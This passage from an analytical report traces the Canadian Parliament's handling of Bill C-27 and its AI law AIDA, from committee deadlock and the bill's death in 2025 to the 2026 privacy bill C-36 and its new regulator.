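Other witnesses wanted to improve the act. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee on 2 November that it must amend C-27 to recognize privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA. The Privacy Commissioner's office proposed stronger language on privacy and the interests of children in the bill's preamble, partly because the preamble would also guide how AIDA was interpreted. Vis read out both recommendations in April 2024 to support a Conservative amendment to the privacy part.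 He was citing witnesses who wanted changes to AIDA while other Conservatives were calling for its removal. The two positions were compatible, since a party can try to improve a bill it expects to oppose, but together they made the Conservatives' aim unclear.

Masse objected more to how the government had structured the bill. He told officials in April that he had wanted separate bills since he first discussed the subject with the minister, and that keeping them together was "a political decision". He had also pressed Champagne on whether companies could use the new tribunal to impose legal costs on the Privacy Commissioner, as had just happened to the Competition Bureau in another tribunal.

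Lemire's main interest was still Quebec. At the October meeting he welcomed the minister's letter for clarifying that Law 25 could take precedence over the federal law on data protection. That concerned the CPPA, but Law 25 also regulates automated decisions, which came under AIDA. Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, which Law 25 added, took effect on 22 September 2023, four days before Champagne presented his amendments. It applies when a business uses personal information to make a fully automated decision. The business must tell the person this by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain which information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can have wrong information corrected and must have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

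If a Quebec lender's software rejects a loan application without human involvement, Law 25 lets the applicant find out why and ask a person to review the decision. AIDA would not have given the applicant either right. It would have required the companies behind the software to check for biased results across all applicants and reduce the risk, which Law 25's rules on automated decisions do not require. Unlike those rules, AIDA's November schedule also covered systems used "in matters relating to" such decisions, even if an employee made the final choice.

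The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and Quebec's Law 25 therefore overlapped less than their shared subject suggests, and a company could have obeyed both. But Quebec businesses would have had to keep two sets of records and deal with two regulators. The November amendments did little to address this. They would have required cabinet to consider whether existing law already covered a class of systems before changing the schedule, but the ministry proposed no exemption for companies that followed Law 25.

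### The Schedule 2 dispute

The committee began clause-by-clause study on 8 April 2024, after 21 meetings on the bill. The Conservatives first proposed four extra meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc said he was sure the aim was delay, and the committee rejected the proposal 7 to 4.

The first amendment on the list only changed "the schedule" of the CPPA to "Schedule 1". That schedule named one organization to which the privacy law would apply, the World Anti-Doping Agency. Perkins pointed out that the new label made sense only because the government planned to add a Schedule 2, AIDA's list of high-impact systems, and he used the amendment to attack that list. "Schedule 2 allows the government to moderate content Canadians can see online," he said, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 116* (2024).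 He asked whether any country besides China had given its government such a power.

Mark Schaan, the senior official present, replied that the schedule only set out which types of AI system would be regulated, and that governments were discussing recommendation systems in many international forums. Joël Lightbound, the chair, repeatedly told Perkins to keep to the numbering, because the committee would debate the content of Schedule 2 later.

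The wording supports Schaan. The fourth class in the schedule covers the use of AI to moderate content on an online platform, including a search engine or social media service, or to decide which content appears first. The platforms do the moderating, and nothing in the class lets an official remove a post or choose what people see. Its inclusion would require a social network to assess whether its ranking system was biased or might harm people, reduce the risks, and have humans oversee the system.

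Perkins could have defended a more limited objection. Cabinet would write the regulations on how platforms must reduce these risks, and the minister could order a company to fix its system. A rule on psychological harm, for instance, might lead platforms to demote lawful posts to be safe. Perkins also said that Simon Kennedy, the ministry's deputy minister, had told a business audience in November 2023 that the provision was meant to tackle online misinformation. A committee motion, reproduced on openparliament.ca, demanded Kennedy's speaking notes and described the speech in similar terms. The ministry's guide gave other reasons for including content moderation, mainly bias against minorities, effects on free expression and harm to vulnerable users such as children. It mentioned disinformation in its discussion of systems that generate synthetic content. If Kennedy said what Perkins reported,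 MPs had good reason to ask for limits on the regulations, though the provision would still have fallen far short of a power to moderate content.

Masse complained that the justice department had asked for the numbering change but sent nobody to explain it, and he spoke of a "lack of trust". He did not take up the argument about censorship. Jennifer O'Connell, a Liberal, called the long discussion of a single numeral embarrassing. The amendment passed by 6 votes to 5, so one of the two smaller parties voted with the Liberals and the other with the Conservatives. The committee still had 155 amendments to consider on clause 2 alone, and AIDA was in clause 39.

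## Deadlock, the end of the bill and its 2026 successor

### Eleven amendments in seven weeks

The industry committee never reached AIDA. On 29 May 2024, when members set the bill aside until September, they were still on clause 2, which contained the entire CPPA. By Gowling WLG's count, they had examined 11 amendments in seven weeks: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government, one from the NDP and none from the Bloc.

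Brian Masse of the NDP gave a much higher figure in December, telling the House that the committee had gone through more than 200 amendments, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386*. He may have been thinking of the number MPs had submitted, which he put at over 240. The law firm's count fits far better with a Conservative MP's statement to the House on 21 May that the committee was only just getting through the CPPA's definitions.

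At the spring's pace, the committee would have needed about three years to get through 240 amendments. That estimate is crude, since committees can speed up once they have settled the most contested points. But an election was due by October 2025, and the Senate still had to consider the bill.

### The tribunal

The committee deadlocked over the tribunal, which would have heard appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and imposed the penalties. The usual argument for such a body is that whoever investigates a company should not also set its penalty. Rick Perkins had made much the same argument against the minister's powers under AIDA.

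The NDP thought the tribunal would weaken the Commissioner. Masse expected Liberal and Conservative governments to fill it with their own people, who could then overrule an independent officer of Parliament. He pointed to the Competition Bureau, which he said had to pay $10 million towards Rogers' legal costs in the fight over the telecom company's takeover of its rival Shaw.

His colleague Charlie Angus went further, saying the Privacy Commissioner had told the NDP that he could no longer make a finding against Clearview AI with a tribunal above him. Clearview had built a facial recognition database from people's photos without their consent. Angus's claim is hard to reconcile with the bill, which left the Commissioner free to make such a finding and gave the company a right to appeal it. The more realistic worry was that a rich company could use the appeal to delay or overturn the finding.

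It is less clear what the other two parties wanted. Masse thought the Bloc was "on the same page" as the NDP and said he did not know where the Conservatives were going. But the committee vote count suggests that none of the three would accept the tribunal as the government had designed it. The Liberals needed only one more vote, and either Masse or the Bloc's member could have prevented the impasse by supplying it.

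According to Masse, the Liberals then filibustered the committee's last two meetings on the bill before the summer. In the fall, the Liberals suggested that the committee study something else while the parties negotiated in private. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister, had promised more amendments, but Masse said on 10 December that the committee was still waiting for them.

### Two motions that split the bill in different places

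The Conservatives had asked the House twice in 2023 to let the committee split C-27. They asked again on 21 May 2024, eight days before the committee set the bill aside. This time they proposed a different split, with only the CPPA in one bill and the tribunal and AIDA in the other.

The MP who moved the motion described a different split. In the speech, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the tribunal seems to stay with the privacy law, and AIDA is by itself. If the motion's wording was deliberate, it offered the committee a way to finish the CPPA and leave the tribunal dispute for later. But the CPPA relied on the tribunal to impose its penalties, so members would have had to give that power to someone else, presumably the Commissioner.

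The same speech blamed AIDA for holding up the privacy law. This was not true in any direct sense, since the committee was nowhere near AIDA. The speech itself contained better explanations: the government had proposed 55 amendments to its own bill, members had added 16 more during the meetings, and the Liberals had been talking out a Conservative proposal to treat financial data as sensitive information. (The Conservatives wanted stronger protection for bank records, partly because the government had frozen accounts under the Emergencies Act in 2022.)

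The speech also included a demand that the party had not stressed before: nobody should be able to use AI to imitate a person without that person's express consent. The example was a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. The government's November 2023 amendments would have required such systems to disclose that they were AI, but disclosure would not have given Johansson any say over the use of her voice.

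The Conservative motion did not change C-27, which was still undivided on 10 December, when Masse moved his own instruction to split it. His version kept the tribunal with the CPPA and separated only AIDA, as the Conservatives had wanted to do in November 2023. Masse and 20 other New Democrats had voted then to end the debate. He now sounded regretful, telling Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc, "Maybe we should have been more forceful instead of trying to co-operate."

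Masse cited considerable outside support. He said the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and a public-interest technology law clinic wanted the bill divided. He also read the names of more than 20 organizations that had written to Champagne in April, from Amnesty International's Canadian section to the Firearms Institute for Rational Education. But those organizations had asked the government to send AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting, whereas his motion would have kept the existing text before the committee as a separate bill.

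Moving AIDA would have kept the privacy law out of a long argument about AI later on, but it would not have removed the main obstacle. The members would still have had to agree on the tribunal first. The Conservatives' May motion addressed that problem better, although the MP who moved it did not explain it that way.

Liberal MP Kevin Lamoureux replied that the government preferred a "holistic approach" and feared that dividing the bill might keep one part from passing, but he did not explain why it was better to risk losing both. The Bloc was friendlier to Masse. Lemire said C-27 was already obsolete when the committee studied it and asked why the government had not introduced a new bill once ChatGPT appeared. René Villemure compared the bill to a rough draft by novices. Lemire had been much more patient in 2022, when he thought it was important to "start somewhere".

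No Conservative spoke in the debate. It began at 1:15 p.m., after three hours on an unrelated committee report, and stopped at 2 p.m. without a vote.

### Who had stalled the bill

By then the parties had been arguing for months about who was to blame for the delay. The argument peaked in the fall of 2024, at the committee's 136th meeting. Champagne had just told reporters in Montreal that the opposition parties had spent over a year doing "everything possible to slow the legislative process", as Michelle Rempel Garner translated his words from *La Presse*. Perkins moved a motion that would have had the committee write a letter in response.

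Liberal member Ryan Turnbull tried to adjourn the debate but lost the vote 6 to 5. He objected to the word "filibuster", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said that members of every party had been asking officials to clarify the tribunal provisions, and that his own long questions were part of that.

Masse hesitated to vote on a news story he had not read, but he thought the government side had been delaying, whatever one called it. Even if Parliament lasted its full term, he said, getting AIDA through was probably "logistically not even possible". He still hoped to save the bill's privacy part, and thought an agreement on it would be useful to whoever formed the next government.

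Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc had voted against adjourning only because he expected the same argument to start again at the next meeting. He proposed a compromise in which Perkins would drop the motion and the committee would send Champagne a letter urging him to be more careful in his public comments about its work. Joël Lightbound, the Liberal chair, offered to write the letter. Perkins withdrew the motion with everyone's consent, so the Liberals had agreed to caution their own minister.

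Champagne's account is not convincing, mainly because he treated the three parties as one. The Conservatives had slowed the bill, most recently over Schedule 2. But the Bloc had voted against pausing the hearings in 2023, and the NDP had helped the government cut short a debate on splitting the bill.

On the tribunal, NDP and Conservative MPs both said the Liberals had been filibustering their own bill, though the two parties disagreed about much else. Lamoureux partly conceded this in December, when he told the House that there had been "an extensive filibuster" on C-27 and that it was "not just government members but opposition members". His statement is difficult to reconcile with Turnbull's denial.

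The Conservatives' account also leaves out that they were holding up business in the House itself in the fall of 2024. By 10 December this had gone on for seven or eight weeks, according to Lamoureux. Even if the committee had settled the tribunal question in October and sent the bill back, the delay might have kept the House from passing it.

The mood was warmer when Champagne appeared at the committee's 151st meeting, late in the year. He told Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc that his comments were "music to my ears", which suggests that Savard-Tremblay had encouraged him to get the bill moving. According to openparliament.ca, Champagne said that nobody wanted progress more than he did and that the government was considering members' suggestions. He added that Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner, had praised the proposed framework as an ideal Canadian version of AI legislation,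 but he did not mention the tribunal.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. C-27 died that day, and the committee's study ended with it (Gowling WLG, *Timeline of developments*, 2026). MPs had voted on AIDA only once, in April 2023, and it passed that vote.

### Bill C-36

The Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney after the April 2025 election but did not bring AIDA back. Carney launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It indicated that the government would address AI's risks through targeted legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Six days later, the government introduced one such bill, to make social media and AI chatbots safer for children.

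Then, on 15 June, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, introduced Bill C-36. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and was the third attempt at such a reform in six years, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). The bill contains no equivalent of AIDA, as Mondaq notes, so the government gave way on the demand that all three opposition parties had shared since 2022. It did so as Villemure had first suggested, by going ahead with the privacy reform without AIDA. The government has not produced the rewritten AI law that he expected to follow.

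Under C-36, people can ask for an explanation when an automated system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, according to Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026) in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*. An applicant in Ontario whose bank used such a system to reject a loan could find out why. But C-36 does not revive AIDA's requirement that companies check high-impact systems for biased results across all applicants, and one applicant's explanation is unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

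The Canadian Civil Liberties Association said the bill offered "scant constraints on AI". The NDP's Matthew Green had found even AIDA inadequate, so C-36 would be a step backwards for him.

C-36 keeps the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, which the Conservatives had asked for since their first speech on C-27 and Champagne had accepted in his 2023 amendments. Gittens and colleagues, who advise businesses at the law firm Bennett Jones, expect it to make companies think about privacy before they launch a product rather than afterwards. The CCLA calls the recognition purely rhetorical, because the bill also makes commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in how the law applies. The CCLA has a point, because a right that regulators must weigh against trade obligations is weaker than the word "fundamental" implies, though it might still matter in close cases.

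**The tribunal and the Privacy Commissioner.** The 2026 successor drops the tribunal proposed in C-27. A new five-member body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, would issue orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, the same ceiling as in C-27. One commissioner would be responsible for privacy.

The NDP had fought the tribunal to protect the Privacy Commissioner, but C-36 ends the Commissioner's authority over the private sector. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG, said this had surprised everyone in the field. In Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* (2026), he described the new commission as a "super regulator" that would be much closer to the government, and said he knew of no similar model.

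The campaign group OpenMedia, which signed the April 2024 letter on AIDA, objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment to Canada. Critics had said much the same about AIDA's commissioner. In 2022 the complaint applied only to AI, but it now also applies to privacy, where Canada already had an independent regulator.

The law professor Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, argued that the new commission was already overloaded because it would also be responsible for online safety. In a later post, Geist added that the commission would take years to set up, so a law meant for 2027 would arrive in 2030 or later.

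The Bloc had wanted Ottawa not to interfere with Quebec's Law 25. C-36 keeps an exemption for provinces with substantially similar laws. It would also adopt Law 25's requirement that companies assess the privacy risks before sending personal information abroad. Guilmain, who practises in Montreal, was not pleased that the bill borrows from Law 25. He doubts that it is a good law and says it has not changed much in Quebec.

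C-36 had not been debated at second reading by late August, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). In *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude*, Morin (2026) reported that MPs were beginning to study the bill by 1 December. Morin also reported that the Bloc agreed with it in principle but objected that the commissioner would answer only to the government.

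The other two parties' positions are less clear. If the NDP holds to Masse's position, it should dislike the new commission even more than it disliked the tribunal. The Conservatives have reasons both to support and to oppose C-36, since it recognizes the right they asked for and leaves out the AI law they opposed, but gives more power to a body close to a minister.

On the day Solomon introduced the bill, the privacy lawyer David Fraser wrote that a regulator reporting to the government and not to Parliament "may be this bill's undoing", in a post reproduced in Routine Proceedings' *A privacy bill that takes away from the Privacy Commissioner* (2026). He might well have been right in the last Parliament, because three opposition parties that agreed on the point could have outvoted the government. The Liberals have since won a majority in the House and on its committees, so the opposition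 would now need some Liberal MPs to vote with it.
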